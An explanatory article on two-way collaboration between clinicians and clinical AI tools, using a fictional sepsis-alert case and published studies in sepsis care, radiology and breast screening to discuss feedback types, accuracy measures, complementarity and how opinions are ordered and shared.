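# Two-way collaboration between clinicians and AI tools: how continuous feedback works, fails and is overseen

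## What changes when a clinical AI tool takes feedback as well as giving output

Clinical AI tools take information about a patient, such as laboratory results, images or notes, and return a risk score, a marked region on a scan, a suggested diagnosis or other output meant to help a clinician decide. Hospitals have mostly used them as one-way systems, in which the clinician acts on the output or ignores it, and nothing the clinician knows or decides goes back to the tool or its makers. In a two-way arrangement, the clinician's input also changes what the tool reports or how its makers build it. Engineers tend to call such arrangements "human in the loop", but the term covers both a doctor who labels scans for training and a doctor who clicks "dismiss", so using it doesn't mean that the clinician's input goes back.

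Sepsis, a whole-body inflammatory response that causes organs to fail, illustrates the difference well because early treatment matters and the early signs are ambiguous. In a fictional hospital, a tool checks the electronic record every fifteen minutes, estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and raises an alert at 15% or more. At two in the morning, it puts a 67-year-old man, two days out from bowel surgery, at 18%. In the one-way version, the night nurse sees the alert. She thinks his fast pulse may only be pain, but she is also worried because he knew where he was at ten o'clock and now does not. She can't enter any of this on the screen. She can only accept the alert and phone the doctor, or dismiss it and probably see it again at 2:15.

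In the two-way version, the alert includes a field for mental state, which the model was designed to use. The nurse enters new confusion, and the tool recalculates the risk as 34%. The doctor orders the missing lactate test and starts antibiotics. Some days later, the team reviews the case and agrees that the patient had sepsis. This is the reference diagnosis, meaning the best available account of what he had. It goes into a file with the nurse's entry and the original score. Three months later, the hospital's sepsis group finds several surgical patients in the file whose confusion came before their scores rose, so it lowers the alert threshold on the surgical wards. The tool's maker also receives the file and trains the next version on it.

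Hospitals have used sepsis alerts that come close to both versions. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 clinicians at a hospital that had replaced a rule-based alert with a machine-learning system called TREWS. One physician complained that the old alert kept prompting for another lactate test even after the clinician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. TREWS has a section for the nurse's assessment and a page where clinicians evaluate each alert. Over two years, clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts.

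### Three kinds of feedback

Within-case feedback changes the output for the current patient but does not carry over to later ones. The nurse's entry about confusion changed one man's score within seconds and affected no other patient's. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes SepsisLab, a research system that also helps clinicians choose which information to add. It estimates the risk now and over the next four hours, ranks the five missing laboratory tests that would most reduce its uncertainty, and shows how each result might change the prediction before anyone draws blood.

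The model in such an exchange is still the one its makers tested, but their test may not have covered this use. If they measured accuracy on old records in which nobody had entered the patient's mental state, their figures are a poor guide to how the model performs once nurses enter it. Nurses will probably enter it selectively, for the patients who already worry them.

Across-case feedback, which carries lessons from past patients over to later ones, can change the tool without changing the model. A hospital can move the alert threshold. If the tool runs on a large language model (a model trained on text that answers in text and can hold a dialogue), the hospital can also rewrite its standing instructions, or keep notes from past cases and supply them with each new one. The change affects every later patient on the wards concerned as soon as someone saves it. The TREWS developers made a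 change like this because clinicians wanted to check warnings against something they could observe in the patient. They had the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This presumably shortened the lead time, but Henry and colleagues think it helped clinicians trust the alerts.

A tool's instructions can change just as quietly. AI Consult is a language-model tool in the record system of Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. It sends the model parts of the patient's record and a ready-made prompt that the clinician picks. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a fourth prompt, "How's my documentation", was added to the original three partway through the study. This gave the tool a new function, although the model stayed the same.

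Retraining changes the model's internal parameters using new data. It is usually the slowest route, since someone has to collect cases, establish their reference diagnoses and test the result. It also has the widest effect, because a new version affects patients in every hospital that installs it, including hospitals whose nurses contributed nothing. The retrained model may perform better overall but worse for some group of patients, and test results from the previous model cannot rule that out.

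The three kinds also differ in how far a mistake spreads and how easily it can be corrected. A wrong entry by the nurse misleads the team about one patient, and someone at the bedside may notice. A badly chosen threshold misleads a whole ward, but an administrator can reset it in a minute. The effects of wrong labels in the training file can spread through a model's parameters, where nobody can locate them.

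A locked tool keeps the same model until its maker releases a new version. The maker may well have trained that version on clinicians' corrections, but retraining alone does not make a tool adaptive. An adaptive tool's model changes in use, continuously or at short intervals, so a nurse may be working with a different model on Friday from the one she used on Monday. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) say in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* that the literature has not properly addressed the regulatory requirements for systems that evolve through human feedback.

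### What a new threshold does to the accuracy figures

The usual measures of accuracy show why moving a threshold matters, even though it looks like a small administrative act. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the tool raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raises no alert. Precision, which clinicians often call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts raised for patients who turn out to have sepsis. Suppose the fictional hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis, and compares two thresholds for the same model.

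| | Alert at 15% risk | Alert at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for the 50 patients with sepsis | 40 | 45 |
| Alerts for the 950 patients without sepsis | 95 | 152 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 84% |
| Precision | 30% | 23% |

The lower threshold finds five more patients with sepsis and raises 57 more false alarms. The model's parameters have not changed, but a test report written for the 15% threshold no longer describes how the tool performs on the ward. Precision is low in both columns because sepsis is uncommon. Even a tool that raises no alert for nine in ten patients without sepsis will raise most of its alerts for patients who do not have it.

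Tools vary considerably on these measures. Henry and colleagues report a sensitivity of 82% for TREWS, with sepsis confirmed in 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated. For the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool from a hospital records company, the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent test that found a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. These figures come from different hospitals and methods, so they are not a direct comparison of the two tools.

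The table cannot show calibration, which is how closely the tool's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the tool is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients given a risk near 20% should turn out to have sepsis. If only ten do, the tool overstates the risk, although it may still rank patients in the right order. Recalibration adjusts the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies without changing the underlying model. It is across-case feedback without retraining, and like a new threshold, it can change which patients trigger an alert.

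### Feedback to the clinician

The tool can also give clinicians feedback on their own work. A record of each alert, the nurse's response and the reference diagnosis can show a ward which dismissed alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. Clinicians seem to want this. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade them to act on a warning before symptoms appeared, their answers included trial evidence and having dismissed an alert for a patient who was later diagnosed with sepsis. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, complain that research too often treats clinicians as just verifiers of AI output, and argue for routines in which clinicians and AI systems learn from each other.

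Madan, Perivolaris and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician interaction with artificial intelligence systems*, found two studies of tools that rated clinicians' care from audio recordings of their conversations with patients. The clinicians reflected more on their practice, but said that low scores could damage their self-confidence. This evidence is limited, because there were only two studies and the search stopped in June 2022, before language models spread through clinics. Scores can also be unfair. At a precision of 30%, seven in ten alerts are false alarms, so a nurse who dismisses most of them may be doing her job well, but a count of dismissals alone would make her look careless.

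### From critiquing programs to cheap dialogue

The idea of a program that starts from the clinician's own thinking is more than forty years old. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, presented ATTENDING, a program that commented on a physician's plan for an anaesthetic. Trainee anaesthetists used it experimentally. Miller objected that the usual expert systems of the time simulated the physician's decision and so ended up trying to tell the physician how to practise. Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care*, define a critiquing system as one that takes the physician's plan first and then discusses its merits against reasonable alternatives.

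ATTENDING stored the possible anaesthetics as a network. Each link was an action, such as giving a particular drug, and carried a list of risks. The physician's plan was one path through the network, and the program looked for other paths with fewer risks for that patient. Rennels and Miller give the example of a man with severe asthma and possibly low blood volume, whose physician proposes to start the anaesthetic with thiopental. The program warns that this could narrow the airways and lower blood pressure. It suggests ketamine, which widens the airways and supports blood pressure, but leaves the choice to the physician. In the same period, Langlotz and Shortliffe similarly reworked ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised on cancer chemotherapy, so that it commented on the oncologist's plan where it differed from the program's own.

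All this was within-case feedback, and to get it the physician had to enter the patient's details, the operation and the plan through menus. Someone also had to encode the risks beforehand. In 1988 ATTENDING was still a research prototype and was not in clinical use.

Prediction models trained on hospital records could run on every patient without clinicians typing in data, which left clinicians only to react to the output. The Epic Sepsis Model shows how that could go wrong. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) recounts that the model's reported success in picking out high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model was picking up clinicians' judgement from the orders in the record, but nobody had planned this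 and clinicians got little in return. At one health system in 2023, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts. Mirugwe contrasts the model with TREWS and attributes much of the difference to the early involvement of clinicians, while granting that the two systems also differed in training data, prediction target and institutional support.

Large language models then made critiquing programs cheap to run, which removed one obstacle to dialogue between clinicians and software. AI Consult is in effect a critiquing program that comments on the clinician's notes and plan, with no menus and no hand-built network. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients, at a model cost of four US cents per patient. Clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes and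 recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

### How much of this researchers have studied

Reviewers at Deakin University in Australia looked for studies in which experts influence a medical AI tool after deployment (*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare*, 2026). Their search covered 2020 to mid-2025 and returned 3,466 records, 3,012 of them unique. They read 1,630 articles in full and kept 15.

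Even 15 is a generous count. In ten of the 15, clinicians could only judge or override the output, so on a strict reading those tools are one-way systems. The other five involved retraining. However, one of these, CLARUS, is a prototype that its developers demonstrated on a synthetic dataset and a kidney-cancer dataset, and in another the clinicians took part while the model was still in development.

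Hospitals may do this more often than the number 15 suggests, because that number is better evidence about publication than about practice. The search required phrases such as "human in the loop", "closed loop" or "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. The abstract of the TREWS interview study contains none of them, so the search would have missed one of the best-documented examples in use. Hospitals also adjust thresholds, and makers retrain models, without writing a paper about it. The number does suggest that a hospital planning a two-way arrangement will find few evaluated precedents to copy, and the review itself notes the lack of rigorous prospective evaluations in real clinics.

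Having found so little, the reviewers propose designs of their own, all of which leave the trained model fixed. In output moderation, the clinician reviews and adjusts a prediction before anyone uses it. In input moderation, the clinician changes or adds to the input data, as the nurse did with the confusion. In internal moderation, the clinician adjusts preset controls such as decision thresholds or calibration settings, but not the learned weights. None of the 15 studies tests these designs as such. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* is most cautious about internal moderation, because repeated threshold changes can move a tool away from its validated performance and may call into question whether it is still a fixed model in the regulatory sense. The reviewers would confine internal moderation to advisory tools and keep the adjustments limited, reversible and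 fully documented. On the fictional hospital's surgical wards, that could mean letting the sepsis group set the threshold anywhere between 5% and 15%, the range in which false alarms have been measured, and keeping a dated record of every change.

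## Deciding whether a two-way arrangement is worth having

Most published studies of clinicians working with AI find that they do better with the tool than without it, but this is weak evidence that a two-way arrangement is worth having. If a tool is more accurate than the clinicians who use it, they can improve their results by accepting everything it returns, without their own judgement adding anything. A fairer test compares the team's score with the scores of the clinician alone and the AI alone on the same cases. When the team beats both, researchers call this complementarity. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) calls it the more compelling case, because if the team beats only the unaided human, it is unclear why a human should take part at all, except for legal or ethical reasons.

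Many studies omit the AI's score when working alone, which this test needs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, 88 of them about diagnosis. Of the diagnosis studies, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 of those also gave the AI's own score. The review counts 121 of the 140 studies as positive, but a study could count as positive for showing faster work or satisfied users, and the reviewers warn against reading the count as an estimate of effectiveness.

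The AI-alone score is useful even where nobody would let the AI act alone. The fictional hospital will not let its sepsis tool prescribe antibiotics. But if the tool identifies the right patients and treatment on the ward is no better than before, the problem lies in how the tool's results reach staff or how staff act on them, and a more accurate model will not fix that.

### The options

The hospital can leave the clinicians to work alone, as they do now. It can install the sepsis tool as one-way advice or as a two-way exchange. Or it can divide the work, so that the AI handles some cases or steps and passes the rest to people. For example, the tool might sort patients into those who need a check every hour and those who can wait four hours, while the nurses do all the checking.

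A two-way exchange takes more work than one-way advice. The nurse has to type at two in the morning, someone has to test how the model performs with her entries, and someone has to maintain the file of past cases. Strong and colleagues describe similar work that measures of speed leave out: clinicians verify outputs, settle disagreements and write down their reasons. So the exchange has to improve on the simpler options by enough to justify the extra work.

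### Why the errors have to differ

Suppose a clinician who reads mammograms misses 20% of cancers, an AI misses 10%, and either can recall a patient for further tests. The pair then misses only the cancers that both miss. If their errors are independent, meaning that the cancers the AI misses are no harder than average for the clinician, the pair misses 20% of 10%, or 2%. If the clinician also misses every cancer that the AI misses, the pair misses 10%, the same as the AI alone.

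False alarms add up too. Suppose each has a specificity of 90% and their errors are independent. A healthy woman avoids recall only if both clear her, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Among 1,000 healthy women, the pair would recall 190, while either alone would recall 100.

| | Cancers missed | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 20% | 90% |
| AI alone | 10% | 90% |
| Either can recall, all errors independent | 2% | 81% |
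| Either can recall, clinician misses all that the AI misses, false alarms independent | 10% | 81% |
| Both must agree to recall, all errors independent | 28% | 99% |

In the fourth row, the hospital pays for both a clinician and an AI but finds no more cancers than the AI would alone, and it recalls 90 more healthy women in every thousand. The clinician and the AI are each as accurate as in the row above, and only the overlap between their misses has changed. A hospital therefore cannot predict a team's performance from the clinician's and the AI's separate accuracy figures, however good they are.

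Physicians and language models seem to make different errors when they work from written cases. One research team gave five language models more than 2,000 cases for which physicians had already submitted some 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses, then simulated what various groups would have concluded. According to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, mixed groups beat individual clinicians, single models, and groups made up only of clinicians or only of models. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to systematically different errors, which let each side make up for the other's failures. However, the researchers combined answers that physicians and models had reached separately, without any discussion.

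Conversation can reduce that separateness. The pair's miss rate is 10% if the clinician always defers to the AI and 20% if the AI always repeats the clinician, which is worse than using the AI alone. The second problem, called content steering, happens only when the clinician's view reaches the AI, which then incorporates the clinician's diagnosis into output that looks independent.

Clinicians' readiness to disagree with an AI tool also changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, before and after the system introduced an AI tool that flagged suspected clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right,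 or they may have stopped checking (automation bias), and the rejection rate can't distinguish between the two. Some radiologists still rejected half the flags after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them. An overlap that a hospital measures in the month of launch may not hold a year later.

### Giving a model the radiologist's opinion

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to measure what an AI gains from a clinician, as well as making the usual comparison of clinicians with and without AI. Some brain tumours light up on a scan after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent, and doctors would like to avoid injecting patients who cannot safely have it or who need many scans. The researchers gave 11 consultant radiologists the hard task of predicting, from scans taken before the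 injection, whether anything would light up after it. Each radiologist read 100 cases unaided, then read them again within the same week with the model's prediction in view. Something lit up in half of the cases.

The researchers scored everyone by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing earns 0.5.

| | Balanced accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
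| Radiologist alone | 0.698 | 0.658 to 0.739 |
| Radiologist shown the model's prediction | 0.743 | 0.711 to 0.775 |
| Model alone | 0.824 | 0.774 to 0.874 |
| Model given the radiologist's view | 0.841 | 0.791 to 0.891 |

The radiologists improved with the model's help but still scored eight points below the model, so one-way advice failed the stricter test here. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the radiologists always did the aided reading second, a few days after seeing the same scans.

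The last row is the two-way result, but no radiologist corrected the model or discussed a case with it. Each radiologist answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers later used a rule to combine these answers with the model's output. The rule's settings determined how much weight the radiologist's view received (between 0.1 and 0.8), how close to 0.5 the model's probability had to be for a case to count as uncertain, and whether to use the radiologist's view only in uncertain cases. The researchers chose the settings on one part of the data and scored the rule on another, so that tuning could not inflate the result.

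A simplified example of within-case feedback, with invented numbers, shows how such a rule can change an answer. The model estimates a 55% chance that the tumour will light up. The radiologist answers no, with a confidence of 8. The rule treats that answer as a 20% chance and gives it a weight of 0.4. The combined figure is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 20%, or 41%, so the output changes from yes to no.

Adding radiologists' views to the model mainly reduced false positives. Specificity rose from 73% to 78%, while sensitivity fell from 92% to 91%. The overall gain was 1.7 points, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The overlap does not rule out a real difference, because both scores come from the same cases, but the study is only weak evidence that the combination is better than the model alone. Ruffle and colleagues make the stronger claim that patients benefited most from an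 AI with human support.

They also report that agreement between readers rose. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, went from 0.338 to 0.484 when each had the other's support. Consistency has some value to a hospital, but it is not the same as accuracy. Eleven people who follow the same model will agree more often, including on the cases it gets wrong.

The model's stated confidence was 10 out of 10 on every case it got wrong by itself. An arrangement that called in a radiologist only when the model's confidence was low would have missed those errors.

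### What the pooled studies add

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of clinicians working with language models, but only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a form that could be combined. Pooling those two gave a ratio of 1.59 in favour of clinicians with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74. That interval includes both a large harm and a large benefit, so the ratio provides almost no information about whether the AI helped.

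In two other studies that used composite scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with AI gained 4.9 percentage points (0.7 to 9.1). A hospital deciding whether to adopt such a tool needs an estimate for a new setting rather than the average across settings, and that prediction interval runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The tools saved no time on average. They improved documentation, but between 26% and 36% of the documents contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

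A larger meta-analysis, by Liu and colleagues, covers 52 studies of human-AI teams in healthcare. According to Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, had already noted a growing number of studies, in fields from medicine to finance and law, in which the combination did no better than its best member alone.

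Nearly all this evidence comes from artificial conditions. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 45 studies with at least 30 participating clinicians each. Two took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the "AI" was advice the researchers had scripted. Volunteers answering an on-screen survey have more time and less at stake than nurses on a night shift. The pooled results are good evidence that a good model does not guarantee complementarity, but much weaker evidence of how often a well-designed exchange on a real ward would achieve it.

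### The case for separate roles

If clinicians often spoil good AI advice, a hospital could separate their work from the AI's. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue for this in an editorial on radiology. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar told the Radiological Society of North America. The society's article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the pair's three models. In the first, the AI goes first, for example by preparing the clinical background from the record before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the doctor goes first and leaves the report and follow-up recommendations to the AI. In the third, the department divides cases between them, so that an AI clears normal scans and a radiologist reads the abnormal ones. Rajpurkar and Topol expect departments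 to switch between models, perhaps using the AI first for overnight chest X-rays and the doctor first when residents are learning.

Rajpurkar's own research explains the pessimism about shared decisions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) summarises a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. On a standard measure, the AI separated diseased from healthy patients better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, but when the AI was uncertain, its advice made them worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI read the cases on which it is confident and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

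*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) directly compared closer and looser arrangements. In four studies by Italian researchers, clinicians diagnosed stored cases with help from a simulated AI. In the loosest arrangement, called displacement, the clinician never sees the AI's answer. If the two agree, the diagnosis stands; otherwise, a second clinician who doesn't know about the disagreement reads the case and settles it.

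| Share of correct diagnoses | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Clinician sees the AI's answer with the case | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Clinician answers, then sees the AI's answer and may revise | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second clinician settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

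Displacement performed best in three of the four, although its lead on the spine X-rays was too small to count. It works like a majority vote. The final diagnosis is right if the first clinician and the AI are both right, or if they disagree and the second clinician sides with whichever is right. If clinicians are right 76% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, these probabilities add up to 87%, which is what the MRI study found. The same reasoning explains the ECG result. Clinicians there were right 54% of the time, little better than chance, so letting one of them settle disagreements lowered accuracy below the AI's own 70%. In endoscopy, the formula predicted 89% and the observed figure was 85%, as one would expect if some cases are hard for everyone.

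A serious limitation of the displacement scores is that the researchers simulated them, by drawing pairs of answers that clinicians had already given. The arrangement also uses more labour. Clinicians and the AI agreed on 68% of the MRI cases, so about a third would have needed a second radiologist, and some of the gain surely comes from that extra reader rather than from hiding the AI's answer. The ECG study is the clearest case of complementarity in the table. Clinicians who saw the AI's answer from the start scored 82%, far above either clinicians or the AI alone, although on only 20 recordings.

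The strongest evidence for dividing the work comes from breast screening, where MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with 105,915 women, tested it. The AI sorted the mammograms, sending those with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two. It also marked findings for the radiologists, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, so the trial tested divided work and one-way advice together. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two readers, with 44% less reading and no significant rise in false positives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports later data showing 12% fewer cancers appearing between screening rounds. That difference was not statistically significant, but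 its direction offers some reassurance that the extra cancers found were not merely harmless ones.

A second Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing complementarity. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers and AI alone found 2% fewer, and neither did significantly worse. Adding a radiologist to the AI seems to have helped a little.

An AI can also refer cases to a physician when it is uncertain. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) tested a model that checked chest X-rays for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. When the model went first and deferred to a physician if uncertain, accuracy was 0.869, compared with 0.847 for the model alone and 0.808 for the physician alone, though the intervals overlapped. When the physician went first and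 deferred to the model, accuracy was 0.824. Putting the model first let it decide up to 79% of cases, but this approach depends on the model's uncertainty being informative, and it was not in the brain tumour study.

### What clinicians still know that the AI does not

As models improve, a clinician's second opinion on the same material is worth less. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to a language model that is now old. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI alone again scored highest, at 87%, though not significantly higher than clinicians who used it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*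 (2026) says that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning, but acknowledges that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of practice.

Written cases leave out the work of gathering information. Someone has already taken the history, felt the tender abdomen and, usually, removed the details that turned out not to matter. The AI and the physician then work from identical text, so the physician can contribute only reasoning, which is where the AI is strongest. Similarly, the radiologists in the brain tumour study looked at the same scans as the model, and they raised its accuracy by 1.7 points.

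The sepsis nurse, by contrast, had noticed the patient's new confusion, which was not in the record, though she did not reason better than the tool. Observations like this are a good reason for two-way exchange, because even a more accurate model would need them, at least until tools can collect them directly.

Context and the patient's wishes can change the plan without changing the estimated risk. If the man had told her he would not go back to intensive care, the risk of sepsis would still be 34% and antibiotics might still be right, but the plan for the next day would change. Scores on a diagnostic test would not reflect this. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) also lists ethical judgement and accountability among people's contributions, since an AI cannot bear responsibility. These are good reasons for a clinician to make the decision, but they don't imply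 that the diagnosis will be more accurate. A hospital that keeps clinicians involved for accountability should not claim better accuracy without measuring it.

### When each option makes sense

Two-way exchange is easiest to justify when clinicians regularly know something relevant that the tool lacks, the makers have tested the tool with that kind of input, and staff have time to provide it. If the hospital also wants to learn across cases, it needs a way to establish later whether the clinician or the tool was right. Sepsis care on a surgical ward can meet these conditions. Scan reading probably does not when the radiologist has only the scan that the model has already processed. In that case, a separate reading, combined with the model's result by a fixed rule, keeps more of the benefit of a second reader.

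Dividing the work between clinicians and an AI tool suits large volumes of similar cases, such as screening, where most patients are healthy and the AI can sort them reliably. The hospital needs evidence that the tool's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. The hospital should also have people check a sample of the cases the AI clears, because otherwise nobody will see the ones it missed.

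One-way advice is enough when the record already holds nearly everything that matters and the clinicians can tell good advice from bad. It may help less experienced staff most, but the evidence is mixed. In Jackson and colleagues' review, six studies found larger gains for non-experts, two found larger gains for experts, and nine found no clear difference. Working without the tool is still the right choice when it misses the same patients as the clinicians do, or when its false alarms would take up more attention than the extra cases it finds are worth.

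Before buying a two-way tool, the fictional hospital can use its own records to check whether nurses' input would help. At the 15% threshold, its current tool missed ten of the 50 patients with sepsis. The hospital can read the nursing notes for those ten and count how many record a worry about the patient before the diagnosis. If seven do, the nurses have useful information that the tool lacks, but if only one does, letting nurses enter their worries will not help much. The hospital should then read a sample of notes from the 855 patients who had neither sepsis nor an alert, because any worry recorded there could become a false alarm in the two-way version.

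## Arranging the exchange between clinician and AI over one patient

Suppose the fictional hospital finds from its nursing notes that nurses' observations would improve the sepsis tool's estimates. It still has to decide how a nurse, a doctor and the tool will exchange information at two in the morning. The nurse could record her impression before or after she sees the tool's 18% risk estimate. The doctor could see her entry and the tool's reasons, or only the updated risk estimate. The hospital also has to decide who can ask for more information, what makes the alerts stop and who makes the final decision.

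### Who gives an opinion first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may stop looking for alternatives, while one who answers first may be reluctant to change their mind. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. The researchers gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was GPT-4, which they customised without retraining, by instructing it to assess each case independently, compare its assessment with the physician's, and invite discussion.

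In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the AI and could read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first worked alone, with references such as PubMed but no language model. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's response, and revised or kept their answers. Graders who did not know where an answer came from marked it out of 19 points, including four for the final diagnosis and next steps.

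| | Mean score | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physician with usual references | 75% | 146 |
| Physician answers first, then sees the AI's opinion | 82% | 146 |
| Physician sees the AI's opinion first | 85% | 108 |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone. That appears to be the median, 89.5%, rounded up, whereas the physicians' scores are means. The AI's mean of 87% is the fairer comparison, and neither group of physicians scored significantly below it. The AI's score is also the least certain in the table. It is based on five responses to each case, and the graders marked only the first three of the AI's seven next steps because it had not ranked them.

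Both groups did better with the AI than physicians did with the usual references. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first). According to the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, the researchers planned for enough cases to detect a ten-point difference, so the trial cannot show that the order makes no difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps (the researchers' "clinically actionable decisions"), the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point on the four-point scale.

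The AI's advice also did some harm. In the AI-second group, scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion, but fell in 12 (8%), nearly always by one point.

The design leaves other explanations open. The 75% baseline is the AI-second group's first attempt, and nobody took a second look without the AI, so some of that group's improvement may have come from thinking again. The AI-second group also received a less independent opinion, because the AI often repeated the diagnoses the physician had just pasted in (content steering). The trial used written cases, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

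Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared serial and concurrent use of their AI system on 82 difficult case reports of endocrine disease. The system, PULSE, is a language model that searches the medical literature. In serial use, five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone, then read PULSE's answers and revised their own. In concurrent use, three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's answer alongside the case from the start.

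Serial and concurrent users were similarly accurate. Serial users got the main diagnosis right in 48% to 56% of cases and concurrent users in 45% to 62%, compared with 57% for PULSE alone. Without help, junior specialists averaged 35% and residents 23%.

Serial users, who had committed to a diagnosis before seeing PULSE's advice, surprisingly ended up closer to PULSE than concurrent users did. Among serial users, the physician was right and PULSE wrong, or the reverse, in only 6% to 15% of cases, compared with 12% to 37% among concurrent users. Concurrent users did better than PULSE more often than serial users did, but they also did worse more often. Huang and colleagues think that late advice pulls physicians towards it, while early advice becomes one source among several. That is possible, but the two groups were different people, 11 in all, and only the concurrent group included residents.

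In the Italian studies by Cabitza and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's answer with the case also did better on knee scans and ECGs than those who answered before seeing it. These results suggest that showing the AI's opinion first reduces accuracy little, if at all, and may improve it, at least when the AI is better than the clinician. An early opinion from a worse AI would presumably do more damage, but these studies hardly test that.

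Asking the clinician first is still useful because it gives the hospital a record of what the clinician thought without the AI. Before the screen shows her the risk, the sepsis nurse could answer one question during her routine observations, whether the patient is newly confused. She would not have to commit to a diagnosis.

### What each side sees of the other's view

When two opinions appear side by side, the clinician has to work out where they differ. Everett and colleagues had their AI combine them in a table listing each diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the AI or both), and a short critique of the evidence. For the man on the surgical ward, one row might show that both the doctor and the AI suspect sepsis, with new confusion as evidence for it and a normal temperature as evidence against. Another might show that only the doctor suspects pain, which would explain the fast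 pulse but not the confusion.

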